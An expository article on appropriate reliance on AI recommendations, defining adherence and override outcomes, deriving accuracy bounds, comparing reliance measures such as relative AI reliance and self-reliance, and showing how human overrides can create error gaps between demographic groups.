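# Appropriate reliance on AI recommendations and its effect on disparities between groups

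## What it means to rely on an AI recommendation appropriately

Appropriate reliance on an AI recommendation means following it when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. The idea applies wherever an AI system proposes a decision and a person has the final say, as when recruiters use software that scores applicants, judges use tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, or doctors use systems that suggest a diagnosis. A common reason for keeping a person in charge is that the person should catch the system's mistakes. Whether this happens affects accuracy. It also affects fairness, because the decision subjects (here, the applicants, defendants and patients) belong to different demographic groups, and the person deciding may catch the mistakes that hurt one group but miss those that hurt another.

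### The four outcomes

Suppose a recruiter has to choose which applicants to interview. Software scores each applicant and uses the score to recommend inviting or rejecting them. The recruiter sees the recommendation and decides. This situation is common. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which more than 55% of human resources leaders in the United States used predictive algorithms in hiring.

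Suppose there are ten applicants, and the system is right about seven of them and wrong about three. "Right" here means that the recommendation matches some recorded fact about whether the applicant could do the job, the outcome label. (Whether that record deserves to count as the truth is a dispute of its own.) Each decision then has one of four outcomes:

- **Correct adherence:** the system recommends inviting a capable applicant, and the recruiter invites them.
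- **Detrimental adherence:** the system recommends rejecting a capable applicant, and the recruiter goes along with it.
- **Corrective override:** the system recommends rejecting a capable applicant, but the recruiter sees something in the CV that the score missed and invites them anyway.
- **Detrimental override:** the system recommends inviting a capable applicant, and the recruiter turns them down.

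The same four outcomes arise with applicants who could not do the job, with "invite" and "reject" swapped. Every correct final decision is either a case of correct adherence or a corrective override.

These names follow Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl's *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Many other researchers say "over-reliance" for detrimental adherence and "under-reliance" for detrimental overrides. But both words also describe a person's behaviour across many decisions. In that sense, a recruiter over-relies by following more recommendations than the system gets right, and under-relies by following fewer. If seven of ten recommendations are correct, a recruiter who follows eight must have followed at least one wrong one, and a recruiter who follows six must have overridden at least one correct one. A recruiter who follows exactly seven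 neither over-relies nor under-relies in this sense, but may still have followed some wrong recommendations and overridden some correct ones.

### Why trust does not show appropriate reliance

Asking recruiters how much they trust the software can't replace the counting, because trust and reliance are different things, though many studies have treated them as interchangeable. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can see directly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between a willingness to accept vulnerability and acting on advice.

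Lee and See describe trust and reliance as parts of a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can intervene, so an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. One client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but decide that this particular advice is wrong.

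*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated trust in automation with dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. A more recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Even with a perfect correlation, they would predict only how often people follow the system, not whether they follow it in the right cases.

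### Why frequent agreement does not show it either

How often the recruiter follows the system is a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter follows the right recommendations. In the example of the ten applicants, if the recruiter follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the recruiter instead follows six correct recommendations and one wrong one, two decisions are wrong, because the recruiter has also overridden a correct recommendation. Each further swap of a correct recommendation for a wrong one adds two more errors, so the recruiter's accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% while following 70% of the recommendations every time.

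Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) use this example to separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. The quality depends on discernment, the ability to override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. Appropriate reliance in the strict sense is perfect discernment, and only the recruiter with 100% accuracy achieves it. The recruiter with 80% accuracy accepts one wrong recommendation and overrides one correct one, but still does better than the system would alone, at 70%. The recruiter with 40% accuracy does far worse than the system.

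Adherence can also rise without any gain in discernment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no indication that the advice was right. Participants who saw the two assessments agree still followed the advice more often, but got no better at telling good advice from bad. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

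Another problem is that a person's decision can match the recommendation without relying on it. A recruiter who rejects an applicant after the software recommends rejection might have done so without the software. Schemmer and colleagues point out that there is an ethical difference between an AI system leading a person to abandon a correct decision and the person being wrong from the start. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, hold that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's initial decision already matches the advice. Some experiments therefore ask for a decision before showing the recommendation, and base their metrics on the cases where the two differ. Outside the laboratory, there is often no record of an initial decision.

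### From misuse and disuse to judging case by case

Concern about people relying badly on machines predates modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation, which they blamed largely on false alarms. False alarms often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition it detects is. Abuse meant designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on operators.

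Lee and See treated misuse and disuse as two forms of inappropriate reliance. In one of their examples of misuse, pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it crashed the plane. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See's remedy was calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match what the automation can do.

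They described reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, though they admitted this was a simplification. For that choice, average performance is a sensible guide. Schemmer and colleagues recount a 2008 example by Wang and colleagues in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, so always relying on the automation counts as appropriate.

A recruiter judges recommendations one at a time, and whether this helps depends on the kind of errors the system makes. If the errors are random, with no detectable pattern, Schemmer and colleagues agree that a person should follow either the system or their own judgment, whichever is better on average. If some errors are systematic, a person may learn to recognise them, and judging case by case can beat both the person and the system working alone. Several studies of AI advice from 2020 and 2021 had already adopted the case-by-case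 definition given at the start of this section.

The meaning of appropriate reliance has never been entirely settled. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature had not defined the term well. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Others call this complementarity, though some, including Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), require only that the person improve on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It defines reliance as the probability of following a recommendation and treats difficulty in telling cases apart as a separate source of loss. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and still found no consensus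 on how to measure appropriate reliance.

The objection has some force, because a definition that looks only at whether a recommendation was correct will fault a recruiter for following a wrong one that nobody could have recognised as wrong. Partly for this reason, Schemmer and colleagues expect perfect scores to remain a theoretical goal. The case-by-case definition seems more useful for measuring how far people fall short of perfect reliance than for deciding whom to blame.

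### Measuring errors by group

So far the applicants have been one pool. To compare groups, we need rates that describe how the decisions fall on each of them. Call an invitation a positive decision. Four measures will do most of the work:

- The **false negative rate** is the share of capable applicants whom the recruiter rejects.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of applicants who could not do the job whom the recruiter invites.
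- The **selection rate** is the share of all applicants whom the recruiter invites.
- The **predictive value** (strictly, the positive predictive value) is the share of invited applicants who are capable.

An error gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of one kind of error. The error that does the harm depends on the setting. In hiring or lending, a false negative denies a deserving applicant the job or loan. In a bail hearing, where "positive" usually means a tool flags the defendant as high-risk, a false positive may keep in jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

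In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants. According to the outcome label, half of group A and a fifth of group B are capable. These shares are the groups' base rates. For now, the recruiter follows every recommendation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Capable and invited | 40 | 16 |
| Not capable but invited | 10 | 16 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
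| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 50% |

Each measure has a corresponding notion of parity. Equality of opportunity, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) use the term in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, requires equal false negative rates, so that deserving people have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and predictive parity requires equal predictive values. The recommendations in the table satisfy equality of opportunity and equalized odds, but not demographic parity or predictive parity.

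This is not a quirk of the numbers. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, and FNR, FPR and PV for its false negative rate, false positive rate and predictive value. Then

$$\frac{PV}{1-PV} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-FNR}{FPR}.$$

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the last fraction is the same for both but the one before it differs, so their predictive values must differ. The exceptions are extreme, such as a recruiter who never invites an incapable applicant. The selection rate equals $FPR + p(1-FNR-FPR)$, so with equal error rates and different base rates it can match across groups only if $1-FNR-FPR$ is zero, which means that capable and incapable applicants are equally likely to be invited. The decisions then carry no information about who is capable, and each group's predictive value is its base rate. The four measures therefore cannot all be equal across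 groups when base rates differ.

Equalizing one measure between the groups changes the others. Suppose the recruiter wants to invite 50 people from group B to match group A's selection rate. Only 20 people in group B are capable, so the recruiter must invite at least 30 of the other 80, which raises the false positive rate to at least 37.5%.

The base rate can greatly change how often a positive result is correct. Von Felten and colleagues give the textbook example of breast cancer screening, with a test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. In a group where 10% have cancer, the figure is about 47%, even though the test's error rates are the same.

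### Why the final decision is what counts

In the table, the recruiter followed every recommendation, so the system's error rates were also the recruiter's. Suppose instead that the recruiter follows every recommendation for group A but is warier about group B, and turns down 8 of the 32 people in group B whom the system recommended inviting. Four of the eight are capable and four are not.

Group B's false negative rate has now doubled, from 20% to 40%, because 8 of its 20 capable applicants get no invitation. Group A's is still 20%, so the decisions have an error gap of 20 percentage points that the recommendations did not have. An audit of the software would miss this gap. A check of the recruiter's accuracy would miss it too, because the four detrimental overrides and the four corrective ones cancel out, leaving 80 of the 100 decisions about group B correct, as before. The recruiter overrode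 a quarter of the correct invitations and a quarter of the wrong ones, and so did not distinguish between them.

Overrides can also help. If the recruiter had instead invited the four capable people in group B whom the system recommended rejecting, that group's false negative rate would have dropped to zero.

Ge and colleagues point out that outcomes depend both on the recommendations and on which people the decision-maker follows them for. They note that most work on algorithmic fairness considers only whether an algorithm is fair in isolation. They cite a study of Kentucky courts by Albright and colleagues (2019), which found that racial disparities in initial bond decisions grew after the courts began using a risk assessment tool, because judges were more likely to override its recommendations for Black defendants than for otherwise similar White defendants.

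## Measuring reliance against the correctness of recommendations

How often a person follows the system sets limits on the accuracy of their decisions but, as the example of the ten applicants showed, doesn't determine it. The limits can be found with a little algebra.

### How adherence limits accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are correct, $A$ the share that the person follows, and $x$ the share of all decisions that are correct adherence. These three numbers fix the other outcomes:

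- Detrimental adherence is $A - x$, the rest of the recommendations that the person follows.
- Detrimental overrides are $p - x$, the rest of the correct recommendations.
- Corrective overrides are whatever remains, $1 - p - A + x$.

Final accuracy is correct adherence plus corrective overrides, which comes to $2x + 1 - p - A$. Once $p$ and $A$ are given, only $x$ can vary. It can't be larger than $p$ or $A$, because nobody can follow more correct recommendations than the system makes, or more than they follow in total. It also can't be smaller than zero or $A + p - 1$, because a person who follows more recommendations than there are wrong ones must be following some correct ones. Putting in the largest and smallest values of $x$ gives

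$$|A + p - 1| \;\le\; \text{final accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - p|.$$

Schoeffer and colleagues state equivalent bounds in the 2025 journal version of their paper. The bounds apply to decisions with two options, where overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the correct decision.

Suppose there are 100 applicants, the system is right about 70 of them, and the recruiter follows 80 recommendations and overrides 20. At best, all 20 overridden recommendations are wrong, and 90 decisions are right. At worst, all 20 are correct, and 50 decisions are right. If the recruiter overrides at random, they follow 80% of the 70 correct recommendations, which is 56, and override 20% of the 30 wrong ones, which is 6. The total is 62 right decisions, fewer than the 70 the system would have got right on its own.

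In an earlier paper from the same research group, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues hypothesised that people's accuracy would be close to the middle of the possible range. But for anyone who follows a larger share of recommendations than the system gets right, the middle of the range is the system's own accuracy (here 70%), so reaching it already takes some ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

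### When a person improves on the system

The system is right in cases of correct adherence and detrimental override. The person is right in cases of correct adherence and corrective override. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{final accuracy} - p = \text{corrective overrides} - \text{detrimental overrides}.$$

So the person improves on the system only if their corrective overrides outnumber their detrimental ones. This is hard because a decent system offers many more chances to override a correct recommendation than a wrong one. The recruiter must be more than 7/3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one if the system is right 70% of the time, and more than nine times as likely if it is right 90% of the time. A recruiter who overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the correct ones has some discernment, but over 100 recommendations from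 the 70% system they make 12 corrective overrides and 14 detrimental ones, which lowers accuracy to 68%.

There is also a limit on how many recommendations a person can override and still be more accurate than the system. Only a share $1 - p$ of the recommendations is wrong, so anyone who overrides at least twice that share can't beat the system. To beat a 70% system, the recruiter must follow more than 40% of its recommendations. For a 90% system, the threshold is 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this makes over-reliance and under-reliance asymmetric, because a person who follows too many recommendations may still improve on the system, but one who follows too few can't.

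In a small sample, a person may also outperform the system by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a system is right on seven of ten recommendations, someone who follows seven of the ten at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the system, and someone who follows nine at random has a 30% chance.

#### Accuracy can rise without better judgment

For a person with no discernment, expected accuracy is $(1-p) + (2p-1)A$. If the system is 70% accurate, each 10-point increase in adherence adds 4 points of accuracy, even though the person is no better at spotting mistakes. If researchers measure only accuracy, an explanation or redesigned screen that just makes the system more persuasive will look like an improvement.

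Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical interventions. Without an intervention, people follow half of the recommendations of a 70% accurate system at random, and are 50% accurate themselves. Both interventions raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct recommendations.

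If the system is always right, a person's accuracy equals their adherence. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers and let 80 of them use ready-made ChatGPT prompts that always led to accurate answers. People who could use the prompts straight away got 49% of the answers right, while those who first had the chance to answer alone got 67% right. This large difference can't show better discernment, because there was no wrong advice to reject. The second group also used about twice as many prompts per person (1.33 against 0.63), so part of the gain may come from more people having seen the answer.

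Splitting results into the four outcomes avoids this confusion. Schoeffer and colleagues split the results of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues this way. One group of participants in that experiment followed 86% of the recommendations of a system that was right 67% of the time. Corrective overrides made up 4.1% of their decisions and detrimental overrides 10.0%, so they were about 6 points less accurate than the system. These figures imply that they followed 85% of the correct recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so they did not distinguish between the two. In the 2024 experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, participants who saw no explanations followed 67% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, and were about 2 points more accurate than the system.

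Schoeffer and colleagues also condense each result into a quality score, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given level of adherence to 1 for the best. The 2021 participants scored 0.29 and the 2024 participants 0.53. It seems doubtful that these scores are comparable across studies whose AI systems differ in accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues consider them so. In both experiments, people followed at least as many recommendations as the system got right, and in that case the score equals the share of overrides that are corrective. A person who overrides at random would then score $1-p$, about 0.33 in 2021 and 0.43 in 2024. Some of the difference between the scores therefore comes from the 2024 system being less accurate.

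### Deciding before or after seeing the recommendation

The measures so far require only the recommendation, the final decision and the outcome label. A concurrent design, in which people see the case and the recommendation together, provides all three. It also resembles how people receive recommendations in many workplaces, but it can't show whether the recruiter would have made the same decision without the software.

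In a sequential design, people make a decision, see the recommendation, and can then revise their decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rate their own confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and give a final prediction and confidence rating. Comparing participants' initial and final predictions shows when they changed their minds and whether that helped.

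A drawback of asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation is that they may become attached to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which some participants classified everyday images before seeing the recommendation and others saw it from the start. Participants who answered first followed the AI less often, which brought their adherence closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final accuracy was lower. Tejeda and colleagues also tried using a cognitive model to infer how people rely on the AI without asking them for a first answer.

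A concurrent design carries the opposite risk, that people anchor on the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, started from the expectation that AI output would influence people more if it arrived during their initial analysis than afterwards. But asking for an initial assessment doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about half the distance from their initial assessment to the AI's (0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it). In a statistical model, the expert's first judgment had slightly more weight than the AI's advice, and the advice had more influence under time pressure.

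The choice of design affects the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. In its summary of earlier studies, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but that experts who decide first also use an AI less when it is more accurate than they are. If a recruiter at work sees the score and the CV together, a sequential experiment will probably underestimate how often they follow the score, whether it is right or wrong. The brain-teaser experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people in it used the AI more after a chance to answer alone.

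### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

With a first answer on record, researchers can concentrate on the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong}}$$

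Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgment would score 1 on both. Suppose a recruiter's initial decision is wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's recommendation in 14 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. Suppose their initial decision is also right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and they keep it in 4. Their relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

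This recruiter switches in 70% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 60% when it is wrong. The recruiter therefore mostly gives way to the AI, and does so only slightly more often when it is right. The two scores would add up to 1 for someone who switched regardless of whether the AI was right.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so the high self-reliance looks more like a general reluctance to switch. With highlighted words as an explanation, relative AI reliance was 38.9% and relative self-reliance was 69.5%. People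 in this condition switched more often when the AI was right (38.9%) than when it was wrong (30.5%), which suggests some discernment.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance. One would expect this if the examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

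The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. This provided enough wrong advice to measure self-reliance. It also made $2p - 1$ zero, so following the AI more often could not by itself raise expected accuracy. However, participants' final accuracy, around 55%, is weak evidence of how they would do with the system's normal mix of right and wrong advice.

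#### The cases these measures leave out

Each case has eight possible outcomes, because the first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer matches the recommendation, since keeping an answer that the AI confirms can't show reliance. They also doubt that changing such an answer counts as reliance, because the person then departs from both the AI and their own first judgment.

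The discarded cases can easily be the majority. Suppose the recruiter above judges 100 applicants with a system that is right in 70 cases. The recruiter's first answer and the system's recommendation are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in 20. Only the other 30 count towards the two measures. If the recruiter never changes an answer that the system confirms, they finish with 68 right decisions (50 + 14 + 4), more than the 60 they started with but fewer than the system's 70.

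### Three views of the same decisions

Researchers have not agreed on whether to count the confirmed cases. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour, and 22 of the 729 search results met their criteria. They sorted these studies into three views. Ten studies take the traditional view, comparing the final decision with the recommendation and ignoring the first answer. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, and assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The dominance view has a name for each of the eight combinations.

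The table shows how each view classifies the 100 cases in the example.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
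| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

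The choice of definition greatly affects the over-reliance rate. On the traditional view, the recruiter followed 26 of the 30 wrong recommendations, a rate of 87%. On the appropriateness view, they gave up a right answer in 6 of 10 cases, or 60%. A third formula, in the appendix to the review, divides those 6 cases by all 30 initial disagreements and gives 20%. It is therefore risky to compare "over-reliance" between two papers without checking their denominators.

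The studies also reported different measures. Sixteen gave the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten gave relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight used the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, which is close to the definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Eight used the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In the example, the agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 67% (20 of 30). Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so Raees and Papangelis don't count them as measures of appropriate reliance.

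Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. These studies are a weak basis for predicting what judges or doctors will do. Experts have more knowledge to help them spot errors, but they also have established routines and more at stake. The measures could be used just as well with experts if someone records their first decision.

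### Computing the measures by group

All of these measures can be calculated separately for each group of decision subjects. Suppose the 100 applicants consist of 50 from group A and 50 from group B. In each group, the system is right about 35 people. The recruiter's initial decision and the system's recommendation are both right in 25 cases per group and both wrong in 10.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
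|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter starts wrong, AI right | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Recruiter switches | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Recruiter starts right, AI wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Recruiter holds firm | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Agreement fraction | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The overall scores of 0.70 and 0.40 do not describe either group. The recruiter switches to the system's recommendation in almost every disagreement about group A, but in only about half of those about group B. They distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones equally well in both groups, as they are 10 percentage points more likely to switch when the system is right than when it is wrong. Decisions about group A are more accurate only because the system is right in two thirds of the disagreements, so switching more often produces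 more correct decisions. If the system had been wrong in most of them, decisions about group B would have been more accurate.

For the same reason, a difference in agreement fractions shows that the recruiter treats recommendations about the two groups differently, but not which group is worse off as a result. The bounds on accuracy also have to be calculated separately for each group, using that group's $p$ and $A$. A system that is 70% accurate overall may be 80% accurate for one group and 60% for the other, in which case the same adherence has different consequences for each.

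Even separate scores for each group don't show the error gap, because they combine false negatives and false positives. In group B, the recruiter stuck to a wrong answer in five cases where the system was right. Those are five false negatives if all five applicants were capable and five false positives if none were, but relative AI reliance is 0.50 either way. To measure each kind of error in each group, researchers have to split the cases by outcome label as well as by group.

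The discarded cases matter even more when studying disparities. Suppose the recruiter and the software both tend to underrate capable people from group B. They will often agree on rejecting such people, and both relative measures leave out those rejections. A recruiter could score a perfect 1 on both measures for both groups and still turn away many more capable applicants from group B than from group A. The traditional view does count these cases, as over-reliance. Studies of disparities that report the relative measures should probably also report how often the person and the system were both wrong about the same case, broken down by group.

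Reliance can also depend on which cases a system gets wrong, even when overall accuracy is the same. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people each diagnose fictitious patients with the help of two AI systems, both of which were right in 30 of the 60 cases shown. One was trained on balanced data and the other on data that heavily over-represented dengue fever, which biased its advice towards dengue. Relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 with the balanced system and 0.12 with the skewed one, while relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 and 0.75 respectively. The errors varied by disease and not by demographic group, but a system whose errors cluster in one group could plausibly have a similar effect.

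Splitting the data leaves few cases per participant. In the hotel-review experiment, each participant saw eight pieces of wrong advice and was initially right a little over half the time, so only about four cases counted towards their relative self-reliance. Dividing those cases between two groups and two kinds of error would leave about one in each category. An experiment on disparities therefore needs many more decisions per participant, or enough participants to pool their data.

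## What counts as a correct recommendation

The measures so far treat every recommendation as either right or wrong. But a recruiter has to decide before anyone knows how well the applicant would do the job, and the record later used to judge the recommendation may be wrong or missing.

### Judging by hindsight or by expectation

Suppose a recruiter is right about 60% of applicants and the software about 90%. The recruiter sees nothing unusual in one application, follows the software's advice to reject it, and so turns down someone who would have done well. Under the case-by-case definition, this is detrimental adherence. Following the advice was still sensible, since always deferring would produce about 10 mistakes per 100 applicants and never deferring would produce about 40.

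*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, calls this kind of scoring outcome-graded reliance and objects to it for two reasons. First, the grade depends on luck. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had a bad result would be judged wrong to have relied on the doctor. Second, identical choices can get different grades. If two loan applications look exactly alike and get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

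Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate if it is expected to do better than the person, and overriding it is appropriate otherwise. By this standard, the recruiter above relied appropriately, regardless of what happened to the applicant.

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on what information goes into the expectation. If it is only average past performance, the recruiter should always defer, and even one who never opens a CV relies appropriately. If it includes the details of the case, a recruiter who missed an obvious warning sign relied inappropriately, even if the software happened to be right. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it tends to fail there. The expectation can also depend on the recommendation itself. If a system almost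 never gives false positives, it makes sense to accept its positive recommendations and scrutinise the negative ones.

The most useful standard is probably based on what the person knew or could easily have noticed. But someone then has to decide what the person could have noticed, a judgment the hindsight standard avoids. Hindsight scores are also still useful for comparing two sets of participants who judged the same cases, because both sets face the same bad luck. They are less useful for comparing groups of people being judged. If the best available information predicts outcomes 90% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B, even an ideal recruiter will make 10 "inappropriate" decisions per 100 about group A and 30 per 100 about group B.

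Experimenters still score by hindsight, as Mishra and colleagues did in the used-car experiment. The expectation standard is easiest to apply in a simulation. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) is a benchmark for language models deciding, for instance, whether to delegate a task to an unreliable partner or verify its work. Each scenario specifies the costs and the rules governing the partner's performance, so the researchers can calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost. For a recruiter's decision, someone has to estimate the probability of each outcome from data.

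### Separating how often from which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues showed how to do this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the person's own first decision as one recommendation and the AI's as another. A decision-maker, who is usually the same person, then chooses between them. The reliance level, $\gamma$, is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ:

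$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's recommendation} \mid \text{AI's recommendation} \neq \text{person's})$$

This is the switch fraction, written as a probability. Guo and colleagues compare expected payoffs to find out whether a reliance level is too high or too low. In the example below, each right decision earns one point, but the scoring could also penalize some mistakes more than others.

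Suppose a recruiter and the software disagree about 100 applicants. Each decision has only two options, so either the recruiter or the software is right about each applicant. Fifty of the applicants have conventional careers, which the recruiter can recognise, and the software is right for 80% of them. The other 50 have unusual careers. The software is right for 40% of these and the recruiter for 60%.

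- The **rational baseline** is the best score from always making the same choice. Always following the software gets 40 + 20 = 60 right, and never following it gets 10 + 30 = 40, so the baseline is 60.
- The **rational benchmark** is the best expected score for someone who sees each case and both recommendations, and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. This person follows the software on conventional careers and the recruiter on unusual ones, and gets 40 + 30 = 70 right.

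Combining the two recommendations can add at most the difference of 10. The ideal rule follows the software in 50 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

Now suppose the recruiter follows the software 70 times and gets 62 decisions right. The best possible use of those 70 would have been to follow it on all 50 conventional careers and on 20 of the unusual ones. That would have produced 40 + 8 + 18 = 66 right decisions. Guo and colleagues can then split the shortfall into two parts:

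$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{70-66}{10} = 40\%, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{66-62}{10} = 40\%.$$

The reliance loss comes from following the software too often, and the discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means telling cases apart and has nothing to do with demographic groups. The recruiter achieved the remaining 20% of the possible gain by getting 62 right instead of 60. One way to get this score is to follow the software on 45 conventional careers and 25 unusual ones.

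By the hindsight standard, all 38 of the recruiter's wrong decisions are failures of reliance. But even the ideal rule produces 30 wrong decisions, so only eight of the 38 come from relying badly. The ideal rule would also score below 1 on Schemmer and colleagues' measures, with a relative AI reliance of 40/60, or 0.67, and a relative self-reliance of 30/40, or 0.75.

#### What the two losses show about earlier experiments

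Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including one from 2021 in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. People with the advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would have done little good.

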